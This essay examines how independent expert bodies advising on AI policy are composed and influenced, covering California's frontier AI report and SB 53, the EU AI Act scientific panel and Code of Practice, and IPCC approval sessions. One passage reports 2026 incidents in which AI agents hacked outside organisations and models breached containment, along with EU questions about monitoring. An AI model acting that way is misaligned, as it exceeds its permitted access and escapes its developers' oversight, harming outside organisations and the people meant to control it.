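On 29 September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. CalMatters reported that he argued it would curtail innovation. The same day he asked three scholars to help the state develop its own guardrails. They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the California Supreme Court.

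The California group had more freedom to give advice than the UN's panel or Bengio's team. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight policy principles. It supports having developers publish more about their models, protecting whistleblowers, testing by outsiders and a system for reporting harm. It takes no position on any particular bill.

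In the two-page *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), the co-leads said they would write a draft with scholars from their own institutions, then ask widely for comments. Outside experts read an early version, the group published a draft on 18 March 2025, and anyone could comment until 8 April. The final report came out on 17 June. Neither the update nor the final report has rules for settling a disagreement among the three co-leads.

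### Forty-seven names

The final report lists 23 authors and 24 reviewers of the draft. The table sorts them by the affiliation printed beside each name.

| Printed affiliation | Authors | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 14 | 1 |
| Berkeley | 5 | 10 |
| Carnegie Endowment | 4, one of them also at Harvard | 0 |
| Harvard Law School | 0 | 4 |
| Other universities | 0 | 5 |
| Other research organisations | 0 | 2 |
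| None given | 0 | 2 |
| Company | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 24 |

The California report came from a much narrower group than the International AI Safety Report, though several people contributed to both. All its authors come from the co-leads' three institutions, and 15 of the 24 reviewers are at Berkeley, Stanford or Harvard, so most reviewers were commenting on colleagues' work.

The authors served "in their own, independent capacity", but some of them work for the co-leads. Scott Singer, one of the two lead writers, and Ian Klaus work at Carnegie, where Cuéllar is president. Four of the reviewers are in the Berkeley college that Chayes runs. Any of them who thought their boss was wrong would have had to say so to that boss. The co-leads may well have welcomed this, but an outsider can't know.

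The two reviewers without an affiliation are Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, and Jason Elliott. A man of that name was a senior aide to Newsom for years. If he is the same person, someone close to the governor commented on the draft before the public saw it.

### Company ties behind the university names

The report lists no author or reviewer under a company's name, but several have founded companies. Li is chief executive of World Labs, a startup that builds AI models of three-dimensional spaces. Its investors include Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against SB 1047. Li was also chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, and Chayes ran research laboratories at Microsoft before moving to Berkeley. Percy Liang, a senior adviser, co-founded Together AI, which rents out computing power for running open models. Ion Stoica, a reviewer, co-founded the data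 company Databricks.

Liang's company gains if officials view open models favorably, and the final report discusses the benefits of those models at greater length than the draft did. He had also argued for those benefits in academic papers, so the longer discussion may have had nothing to do with his company.

The final report has no declaration of interests and no statement of who funded it. The one tie that Bommasani and colleagues disclose, in a footnote, is that some of them had also written the federal advisory committee's recommendation on which they base their case for reporting harm.

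The institutions also take money from companies. Stanford's institute and Berkeley's AI laboratory both run programmes that companies pay to join, and Carnegie accepts corporate donations. The report has no funding statement, so readers can't tell whether any of that money supported the people who wrote it. Even if it did, a general grant to a large university is a weaker reason for concern than a founder's stake in a startup.

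### What changed between March and June

More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the responses, so companies and their associations sent at least 15. The group promised not to publish responses or attribute them to their senders. The report's final section summarises the criticisms by topic and lists the main changes, which is more than Bengio's team provides. But it attributes the changes to feedback, further review and the pace of events, without saying which led to each change. To trace a change to a comment, readers have to find commenters who published their own letters and compare those letters with the final text.

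The clearest match concerns free speech. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, warned that courts might treat mandatory disclosure as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. The final report has a paragraph on this problem, which cites the center's guide to the subject for its legal test. Someone else could have raised the same point, but the citation makes the center the most likely source.

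The center had less success on third-party testing. It complained that the draft left out tests that independent experts run before a model's release, and asked the group to consider how to persuade developers to give those experts access. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose such tests, including how much access the testers had and whether the developer paid them. They also suggest lighter reporting duties for companies that test thoroughly before release. But they don't propose a specific way for outsiders to get access to an unreleased model, which was the center's main request.

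The group seems to have rejected requests about whistleblowers from two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. The group's draft discussed actions that pose a risk and "violate company policies" without breaking any law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, feared that lawmakers would protect employees only when a company had broken its own rules, which would let a company avoid complaints by having weak rules. They asked the group to drop or qualify the phrase, and to mention section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which already protects employees who report lawbreaking.

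The final text keeps the phrase and does not mention section 1102.5. This is hard to understand in a report advising California's lawmakers, especially since one of its co-leads is a former justice of the state's highest court. Bommasani and colleagues say only that they "maintain different views" on many of the criticisms. They did expand the discussion of protections for people who aren't employees, such as contractors, although Bullock and Arnold had not asked for this.

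The third comparison is about thresholds, which determine the models or companies a law covers. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Other laws use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10^25 calculations. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in a second comment on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, asked for more emphasis on updating these thresholds. They pointed out that better algorithms or distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) can produce a capable model that falls below the threshold.

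The final version gives more weight to updating and mentions both techniques. Arnold and Bernardo may have influenced this, but many other commenters also asked for adaptable thresholds, and the two techniques were common knowledge in the field. Arnold and Bernardo had also called compute an "excellent initial filter". Bommasani and colleagues are less enthusiastic, writing that if policymakers use compute thresholds "at all", these may work best as a first filter. They list stronger criticism of relying on compute alone among their changes. Commenters disagreed about this, and the group moved towards the sceptics without explaining why.

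Other matches are looser. The Transparency Coalition, in *California’s AI Working Group Report is good*, asked for examples of incentives from other industries, and the final text has more on rewards and penalties. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*, warned against "safe harbors" that limit companies' liability, and the report's authors clarified that their safe harbors would protect outside researchers, not developers.

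The group's list of changes omits a revealing one. In March, the draft referred to "those who speculate about the most extreme risks", according to MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance* (2025). In June, the same sentence referred to "those whose analysis points to the most extreme risks". The authors were still uncertain whether these people are right, but now described their work as analysis rather than speculation. A commenter may have objected to "speculate". The authors may also have changed their minds, since the final version adds paragraphs on risk, based largely on what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had recently reported about their own models.

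### Lessons from tobacco, oil and the internet

Bommasani and colleagues count history as evidence because they consider the science of testing AI too immature to guide policy alone. They draw three main lessons. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about cancer, which shows the value of making companies publish their findings. Oil companies predicted global warming accurately but cast doubt on it in public, so outsiders should check companies' claims. The internet's designers built it for a small community of trusted users, and its weak security was very hard to fix later, so governments should act early.

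A panel of toxicologists or economists would probably have chosen different evidence. According to the acknowledgements, the draft's reviewers came from computer science, economics, engineering, information, law and public policy. History and medicine are not on that list, and their absence shows in an error about an early study of smoking. The authors credit the study to "Doll and Bradford", and their reference list calls the second man Donald Bradford. He was Austin Bradford Hill, one of the most famous medical statisticians of the twentieth century. The authors also put the annual cost of poor internet security in the millions of dollars, although the title of their source gives a figure in the hundreds of billions.

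These slips don't damage the argument, but the choice of cases might. In all three, the people who gave early warnings turned out to be right. The authors looked for moments when regulation could have made a difference, which is a reasonable way to study missed opportunities. But it can't show how often early warnings about a technology are right, which is what a legislator deciding whether to act on a warning about AI would most like to know. A case in which the feared harm never came, or in which an early rule did damage, would have helped. Some commenters also asked for examples of policy failures. The authors added shorter examples of regulation that worked, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, but these don't show how often warnings are wrong or early rules do harm.

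The tobacco and oil cases also support transparency less strongly than they first appear to. Independent researchers had published strong evidence on smoking by the 1950s, and academic climate projections agreed with the oil companies' private ones, but governments were still slow to act. The authors concede that transparency alone is not enough, because companies can confuse the public even when good evidence is available. They argue that independent assessment could have led to better climate policy, but they don't explain why one more independent source would have succeeded when the existing ones had failed.

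Politics at the time also affected which lessons the group drew. When the final report came out, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, as described in Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study*. Singer said in The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* that the federal conversation had "completely shifted" since the March draft. The group revised its case studies to say more about relations between the states and Washington, and added to the tobacco case that weaker federal rules had overridden stronger state ones. This is accurate, but it also suited a state that wanted to keep its power to regulate.

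The authors' own research is also prominent. At least 21 of the 145 references list one or more of the 23 authors, and Rishi Bommasani, the other lead writer, appears in 15 of them. The transparency section relies on an index he and Liang helped create, which scores developers on how much they disclose. The report quotes average scores of 15% to 47% for particular topics, such as training data and effects on society. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites the index's overall average, which rose from 37 points out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. The low scores were relevant because the authors were looking for the areas with the least disclosure, but a legislator who saw only those scores would not learn that companies had become much more open within seven months.

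### Praise from both sides

The draft pleased people who had fought each other over SB 1047. CalMatters quoted a tech trade group that liked the effort to avoid duplicating existing rules. It also quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, an SB 1047 supporter who called the draft progress but asked for more specific proposals. Anthropic welcomed the focus on transparency and said it already followed many of the recommendations. A company in that position has little to lose from a disclosure law and may gain if its rivals have to bear the same costs.

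The draft drew criticism from both sides. Jonathan Mehta Stein, whose group had sponsored bills to protect voters from AI, told CalMatters that it mainly urged California to "wait and see". The AI Alliance, a coalition launched by IBM and Meta, used its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* to ask the authors to explain why the state needed new rules at all. It also objected that they discussed open models only in connection with transparency. The authors lengthened that discussion but left it in the section on transparency.

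Wide approval may be a sign of balance, but people also agree more easily on a principle such as "greater transparency" than on a rule with a deadline and a fine.

### From the report to SB 53

After the draft appeared, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, said he was considering which of its recommendations to put in a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed that bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In line with the report's principles, the law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, and protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

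Wiener had already proposed disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting in SB 1047, his vetoed bill, so the report shouldn't get too much credit for them. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, noted in March that the draft's principles closely echoed the bill.

SB 53 departs from the report on some details. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against relying on compute alone and had cautioned against customary measures of company size. The law combines the two, covering models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and placing its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It also protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, wording very close to what Bullock and Arnold had recommended and the group had left out.

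The report probably mattered more to the politics of SB 53 than to its drafting. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a second bill built on principles his own experts had endorsed. He might have signed it even without the report, because SB 53 was milder than SB 1047 and some prominent opponents of the earlier bill approved of it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

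### The governor's choice of authors

Newsom had just vetoed SB 1047, so he had an obvious interest in what the experts said next. He chose the co-leads himself, and one of them, Li, had lobbied against the bill. The final report has a section on what had changed since the veto but no judgement on whether the veto was right. The group's criticism of compute thresholds also fits Newsom's veto message, in which he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

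The best reply to concerns about Newsom choosing the authors is that they endorsed much of what he had rejected when he vetoed SB 1047, and warned that the opportunity to regulate might not last. The bill's author was evidently pleased. Two of the reviewers, Bengio and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, had publicly supported the bill. There is no public evidence that Newsom or his staff asked for a change to the text.

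This reply works well against the charge that the authors wrote what they were told, but less well against the suspicion that Newsom picked people whose honest views he could accept. He had not rejected all regulation, and a moderate report on transparency may have been just what he wanted. MultiState thought the draft might show the "ceiling" of what he would sign. If so, he didn't need to interfere, because the choice of co-leads had already made a much tougher report unlikely. California could easily have reduced that suspicion by letting the legislature, which had passed SB 1047, name one of the three co-leads.

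## The European Union: experts without ties to AI providers

The European Union bars anyone with a job or a contract with an AI provider from its main expert body on AI, a scientific panel of 60 members. A provider is an organisation that puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name. The rule would presumably have excluded all six company employees on the UN's panel. The EU must also publish its experts' declarations of interests, whereas the UN only has to collect them.

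The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. It does not write a regular report for governments. A warning from its members can lead to an investigation of a named company, so companies have more to gain from influencing this panel than from softening a paragraph in the International AI Safety Report.

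### Sixty seats and thirty countries

Article 68 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works and limits it to 60 members, who serve renewable 24-month terms. Applications were open from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission published the members' names on 1 June 2026 with *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

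Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that Commission officials planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until the Commission gained full investigative powers a year later. The panel had no members for ten of those twelve months.

National quotas limited the choice of experts. Each of the 27 EU countries, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, gets one to three members if it has a qualified applicant. Together, their nationals must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, doubted in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply someone ready to deal with frontier AI. Zenner also wrote that national governments had pressed the Commission to include the quotas.

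The European Commission's list of members has 49 people from these countries, one more than the minimum, including at least one from every EU country. But the quotas apply to nationality, not workplace, so they probably excluded less expertise than Zenner feared. One of Lithuania's two members, Mantas Mazeika, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, according to CAIS's *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). The Irish chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at the University of Cambridge. Four other members work or have worked at his research centre there, and ten of the 60 belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. The members are therefore somewhat less independent of each other than their 37 nationalities suggest.

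### What counts as a tie

Under the regulation, a member may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one at any time during the term. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) extends this rule to candidates from the day they apply.

The regulation then adds the words "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". This phrase may describe every contract with a provider, or it may limit the ban to contracts that could sway the expert. The second reading would avoid barring everyone who has a contract with a provider because they pay for a chatbot, but it would also let a member argue that a small consulting job is harmless. The call's version of the ban has no such qualification.

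Applicants also fill in a declaration form that covers many ties the rule does not forbid.

| Tie | Does the rule forbid it? | What the applicant must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Current job or consulting contract with a provider | Yes | All such work |
| Past job, consulting or unpaid post | No | The past five years |
| Grant or other research support | Only if it puts the expert under contract with a provider | The past five years, including support for the expert's institution |
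| Seat on a decision-making or scientific advisory body | Only with a contract | The past five years |
| Shares | No | Current holdings above €10,000 in one company, or 5% of its votes |
| Patents and other intellectual property | No | Any that the panel's work might affect |
| Expert testimony or advocacy for an organisation | Only with a contract | The past five years |
| Interests of a spouse, parent or child | No | Any known interest that could seem to undermine independence |

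A researcher could apply to the panel within days of leaving an AI developer. Several members formerly worked for developers: Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls at Google DeepMind. This experience may have helped their applications, since the Commission wanted people who understand frontier models.

The question about shares is more lenient than it looks, since someone with €9,000 in each of five AI companies, or €45,000 in total, can truthfully answer "no". The form ends with a question about anything else that could seem to undermine the applicant's independence. A careful applicant would mention the shares there, but others might not.

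Another gap is that the ban applies to the expert personally. At least on a literal reading, it does not cover a contract between a developer and a member's organisation. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

The form also asks about ties to nonprofits and governments with an interest in the field, so experts should declare a grant from a foundation worried about AI risk just as they would a grant from Google. These ties matter because campaigners, like companies, want things from the AI Office. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, a think tank that presses for strict enforcement of the AI Act.

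### How to read the declarations

The Commission publishes the members' declarations and biographies together in one PDF, which puts the panel well ahead of the UN and California on disclosure. But simply counting the "yes" answers is misleading, because the question about research support covers the "research entity" to which the applicant belongs. A computer scientist whose own laboratory Google funds must answer "yes", but a philosopher may have to give the same answer because Google sponsors engineers elsewhere in her university. The descriptions that applicants write under each question are a much better guide to their ties.

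If a candidate answers "yes", Commission staff decide whether the interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject her or appoint her with restrictions, such as not drafting an opinion or voting on it. The call commits the Commission to publishing the declarations, but not its decisions about them, so the public may learn that a member has a tie without learning whether the Commission restricted her work.

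The Commission also asks search engines not to list the forms, presumably to protect the relatives named in them, so a journalist who searches for a member's name is unlikely to find the form. It promises to keep each form online only while the member serves. Anyone studying in 2030 how members' ties related to their advice may need copies saved while the forms were still online.

### Whether to manage conflicts or exclude them

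The Irish Council for Civil Liberties wanted a much stricter test. In a letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), it warned that AI providers had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. In its view, officials cannot manage conflicts of interest in such a field and have to eliminate them. It also argued that if the panel was not objectively impartial, providers would challenge decisions in court and win, as a drug company had done that March.

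Zenner took nearly the opposite view a year later. He argued that the best people in AI often have some contact with companies through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models by attacking them. He thought this was acceptable if enough panel members had no such ties and the panel as a whole was impartial.

The rule forbids a current testing contract, which Zenner would tolerate, but permits many of the university grants that the council distrusts. The council believed that the Commission would easily find excellent experts without conflicts of interest. That is plausible for law or ethics but less so for testing frontier models, because outsiders can usually test a model before release only if its developer lets them.

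Zenner's argument has a weakness too, because it works for decisions that all 60 members take together, while small teams do much of the work. For each task, the Commission may appoint one rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. If a fifth of the members had a tie to a company and teams were picked at random, about half of the three-person teams would include at least one of those members. The regulation requires the Commission to consider possible conflicts of interest when it picks the three, so the choice of team may matter more than the balance of the whole panel.

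### How outsiders get inside information

Because of the ban, the panel loses the inside knowledge that current company employees could bring. Former employees can supply some of it, but their knowledge soon goes out of date. Someone who left OpenAI in 2024, for example, has not seen first-hand how the company built its 2026 models.

The panel can partly make up for this with legal powers that no other group in this field has. Bengio's writers, for example, can only ask companies to share documents voluntarily. If a rapporteur on the panel needs a company's documents and at least a third of the members agree (20, if all seats are full), the rapporteur can ask the AI Office to obtain them. The office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, the Commission can formally request the documents.

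The procedure has two drawbacks. First, the rapporteur must show that the request goes no further than the task requires, which is hard for people who do not know what documents exist. An outsider can only describe the test report that an insider could request by name. Second, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read the documents received. A qualified alert, which is a formal warning to the AI Office, needs a majority of 31 of the 60 members, so at least 28 of those votes would come from members who had not seen the documents.

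Members can also learn from hearings and model evaluations. If three members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing with companies and other groups, and the Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded. The Commission can also appoint a member to evaluate a model on its behalf, and testing a model directly may be more useful than relying on the recollections of someone who helped build it.

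### The meeting of 9 October and what followed

The panel had been in place for four months when it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The meeting covered recent incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

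After the special meeting, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, cites a press report that the office also asked whether new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That was one of the subjects on 9 October, so the question may well have come from the panel, though the Commission has not distinguished the members' questions from its own.

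These questions are sensible and require no inside knowledge. Asking for every incident is a good approach when an expert doesn't know which ones to ask about. But the answers will come from the companies, so even an expert with no ties to OpenAI may have only OpenAI's account of what happened. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and others complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

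It is also unclear whether the panel's members will see the replies. The regulation gives a rapporteur access when the panel initiates a request, but the Commission describes these requests as coming from the AI Office and including questions from the panel.

The members first met in person on 23 November in Brussels, where they discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's account of the meeting does not mention a qualified alert. This is weak evidence that the panel has issued none, because the regulation requires the Commission to publish opinions and recommendations but does not explicitly require it to publish alerts.

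### The panel's dependence on the Commission

The rules protect members' independence from companies much better than their independence from the Commission. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide the secretariat, which handles conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The members recommend a chair, but the Commission appoints one. The Commission also chooses the rapporteurs, and the panel cannot request a company's documents until a rapporteur has been appointed.

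Pay could also affect which risks members investigate. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Few members would suppress a serious warning over a fee, but some might spend their available time on paid requests and never look for dangers the office has overlooked.

Article 68(4) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, protects the members from direct pressure by forbidding them to seek or take instructions from anyone. A majority can send an alert even if the Commission does not want it. The AI Office must evaluate the alert within two weeks but can close the case without acting.

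### The Code of Practice: independent drafters and private meetings

The Commission had already used independent experts to draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is a set of rules, so its drafters had to decide what developers should do about a risk, whereas people writing an assessment decide how strong the evidence for that risk is. The Code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that sign it get a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the rest have to show it by other means.

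Thirteen experts led the drafting in four working groups, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, civil society and universities. The chairs included Bengio, Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Work began in September 2024, and the Commission published the result on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

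Ten days before the Code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access. They wrote that these companies had held bilateral meetings and that only they had seen the latest version of the text. They did not name the companies or say when the meetings took place, so readers cannot check much of the accusation. Paul Nemitz had just retired from a senior post at the Commission and may have had good sources. Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society, which wanted a strong Code.

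The Commission describes the Code as the work of independent experts in a "multi-stakeholder process". That could be true even if everything Nemitz and Oueslati alleged is also true. The experts could have written the whole Code without taking money from any developer, and the Commission could still have shut out other participants at the end by deciding who saw the draft, when they saw it, and who got a private meeting about it.

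The companies also had leverage over the Code that they lack over an assessment such as the International AI Safety Report, which doesn't need their signatures. A voluntary code that no large developer signs looks like a failure. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by whether big companies signed it, so refusing to sign became a way to push for weaker rules. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the Code was published, that it would not sign. Even a drafter with no financial ties to the companies would have known that a strict sentence might lead one of them not to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating its position, since it could have given the Code official force without the companies' consent.

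Early access would not by itself prove that the companies obtained a weaker text, and when the accusation was made, it was too early to compare the version they saw with the published one. The list of signatories is also inconclusive. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the 21 companies that signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The companies may have signed because the Commission had softened the text for them, or because signing was the easiest way to comply with a law that applied to them anyway.

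Signatories have since set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. Civil society groups can advise the Commission through its Advisory Forum, but companies are also members.

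## The climate panel: what happens when governments approve the text

No government can delete a sentence from any of the AI assessments described so far, but governments regularly do so at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that Bengio named as his inspiration. Their delegates go through each summary for policymakers line by line, and a sentence stays only if they all accept it. The IPCC also publishes the comments on its drafts, so researchers can measure some of the influence that outsiders can only guess at in the AI reports.

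### From nomination to approval

Three working groups produce each full assessment, covering the physical science, the effects of warming, and ways to cut emissions (mitigation). Governments approve an outline of each report before the writing starts, as Pearce and Mahony explain in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2023), so they influence the topics as well as the final wording.

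Governments nominate authors, and an elected bureau chooses among them. For the sixth assessment, which ended in 2023, the bureau picked 721 of 2,858 nominees, according to *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026). A government can therefore nominate many candidates but can't be sure that any particular one will be chosen. Company employees are also eligible. About 6% of the latest mitigation report's authors worked in the private sector, some of them at Saudi Aramco and Chevron.

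The bureau is fairly close to governments, which nominate and elect its members. An advisory group on conflicts of interest called this an "inherent conflict of interest", according to the official report of the panel's Berlin session (IPCC, 2014). The panel's own conflicts committee added that the panel's leaders should not also negotiate in bodies that use its findings. Some delegations rejected this, arguing that developing countries have too few climate experts to spare them from either job.

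Experts and governments comment on the drafts, and the authors answer each comment in writing. A smaller team drafts the summary. Hughes (2024) reports in *The Politics of Approval* that 34% of these drafters in the last two assessments came from the United States, Germany and Britain.

The approval session usually lasts about five days. Staff project the draft on a screen, and delegates propose changes. The passage's authors sit on the podium and say whether each change fits the underlying chapter. If delegates can't agree, the chair sends them to a contact group, a smaller meeting with the authors. The rules allow a government to have a differing view recorded, but when time runs short, delegates often delete the disputed text.

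The authors can resist a summary sentence that contradicts their chapter, but they can't stop delegates from deleting one that agrees with it. The authors control the wording of the chapters, which governments "accept" as a whole without negotiating the text, though the IPCC makes some changes to keep the chapters consistent with the approved summary.

All 195 member governments have equal power in the session in principle, but about 30 do most of the talking. Most countries that have attended the approval of a synthesis report, which combines the three working groups' findings, sent a single delegate, who can't attend two contact groups at once. Hughes counted the interventions recorded during the sixth assessment's working group sessions and found that the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of them.

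### Berlin, April 2014

The most famous deletion concerned charts that grouped countries by income. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, only developed countries had to meet emissions targets. By 2014 governments were negotiating a successor, and rich countries wanted to revisit that division. The charts in the draft summary on mitigation sorted countries into four income groups, which drew attention to middle-income countries whose emissions were growing quickly. Diego Pacheco, who led Bolivia's delegation, said developing countries worried that rich ones would use the charts to reopen the question of who should bear the cost.

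Governments had already disagreed in their written comments. One comment, which Hughes attributes to the developed countries' side, called a sentence on those countries' historical responsibility "biased" because developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions between 1850 and 2010. China complained that the summary dwelt on the years 2000 to 2010 and neglected emissions per person. The argument was about which true numbers a minister should see first, which the authors' expertise could not settle.

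A contact group met over three days and failed to agree. The session then removed four figures and all the text on income groups, along with the references to the relevant parts of the full report. The summary also lost material on international cooperation.

The Center for American Progress noted that the approved summary still reported that global emissions had grown by 2.2% a year from 2000 to 2010, up from 1.3% a year in earlier decades, and that climate safety would require cuts of 40% to 70% by mid-century. The income groups stayed in the chapters and in the Technical Summary, a document of about 100 pages that governments don't edit. Thirteen countries, including India, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Venezuela, recorded reservations about the income groups in the report, even though the summary no longer contained them.

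Anyone could still find the research in a longer document, so nobody had suppressed it. But authors told Hughes that in most cases only reviewers, colleagues and students read a whole chapter. Ministers and journalists read the summary, which did not indicate that anything was missing.

Some of the scientists published the deleted figures in the journal Science that summer, alongside three commentaries by participants. They disagreed about how bad the outcome was. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the mitigation group, said the document had not become a summary "by policymakers", although he would have liked more consensus, particularly on how past climate policies had performed. He also said that his group's attempt to be open about facts and values "came under attack in Berlin", according to the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014). He thought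 the IPCC would become less relevant to policy if it could not find a way to assess policies in its approved summaries.

In *Political implications of data presentation*, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha defended government approval. They thought that complaints about government overreach were too simple, and that shielding the summary from governments would make it less useful, because approval gives governments some ownership of it. The Harvard economist Robert Stavins, who had drafted the deleted text on cooperation, was angrier. He wrote to the bureau that delegates had "worked to suppress text" that might weaken their negotiating positions, and later posted the letter and the deleted section on his blog. But two years later, he and Edenhofer co-wrote a paper on reforming the IPCC (Chan, Carraro and colleagues, 2016) that still called it an important line of communication between scholars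 and policymakers.

Another defence of the delegates is that scientists from a few rich countries write much of the summary. Hughes sees the approval session as the place where developing countries can contest how those scientists frame the problem. The International AI Safety Report, whose writers are mostly Western, could face the same challenge. But deletion is a crude way to correct a one-sided presentation. Delegates could have kept the income groups and added a chart of emissions per person, if they had been willing to agree to both.

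### What the counts show

Berlin was an extreme case. *How IPCC Science-Policy Interactions Shape Its Policymaker Summaries* (2016) examined every revision to one summary that its researchers knew well and found that most came before the approval session. The earlier changes were mainly about clarity and rigour. In the session, governments put more emphasis on policy relevance, more complete lists of examples and nuances of expert judgement. Chris Field, a former IPCC co-chair, has called the approval process "a little jewel", according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, though he is hardly neutral, having run such a process himself.

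Approval also makes summaries longer. The 2022 mitigation summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during its approval session. Some additions may have been useful, but Hughes suspects that certain governments wanted fewer people to read it.

The written comments provide a more direct test of whether membership matters. Crippa and Bayer collected all 4,954 government comments on the draft of that 2022 summary and traced each one to the authors responsible for the passage. Of the 3,646 comments they analysed, 31% led to some change and 8% led to a deletion. Authors were more likely to accept a government's comment when more of those responsible for the passage worked in that government's country. For example, British academics made up 12% of the author team for a paragraph about energy demand, which raised the chance that the team would accept a British comment by about nine percentage points.

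This analysis is better than most in the field. It compares comments on the same passage and allows for some countries' comments succeeding more often everywhere, perhaps because those countries have more staff to write them. Surprisingly, the effect came from academics. Authors who worked for ministries, companies or other organisations did not clearly favour their home governments. Crippa and Bayer think academics have career reasons to be accommodating, since governments fund research and fill prestigious posts.

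The pattern may have a more innocent explanation. A British official commenting on energy demand may have consulted the same British research groups that supplied the authors, and so may cite work the authors already trust. The authors would then accept the comment because they think it has merit. The researchers also ran an experiment in which IPCC authors judged invented comments labelled with randomly chosen countries. Academics showed no favouritism towards their own country, but the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect, and authors may judge more fairly when they know they are being watched. The pattern in the real comments is fairly well established, but its cause is still uncertain.

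The same test would be worth running on the International AI Safety Report because many of its writers work in the United States, but it would require the unpublished review comments.

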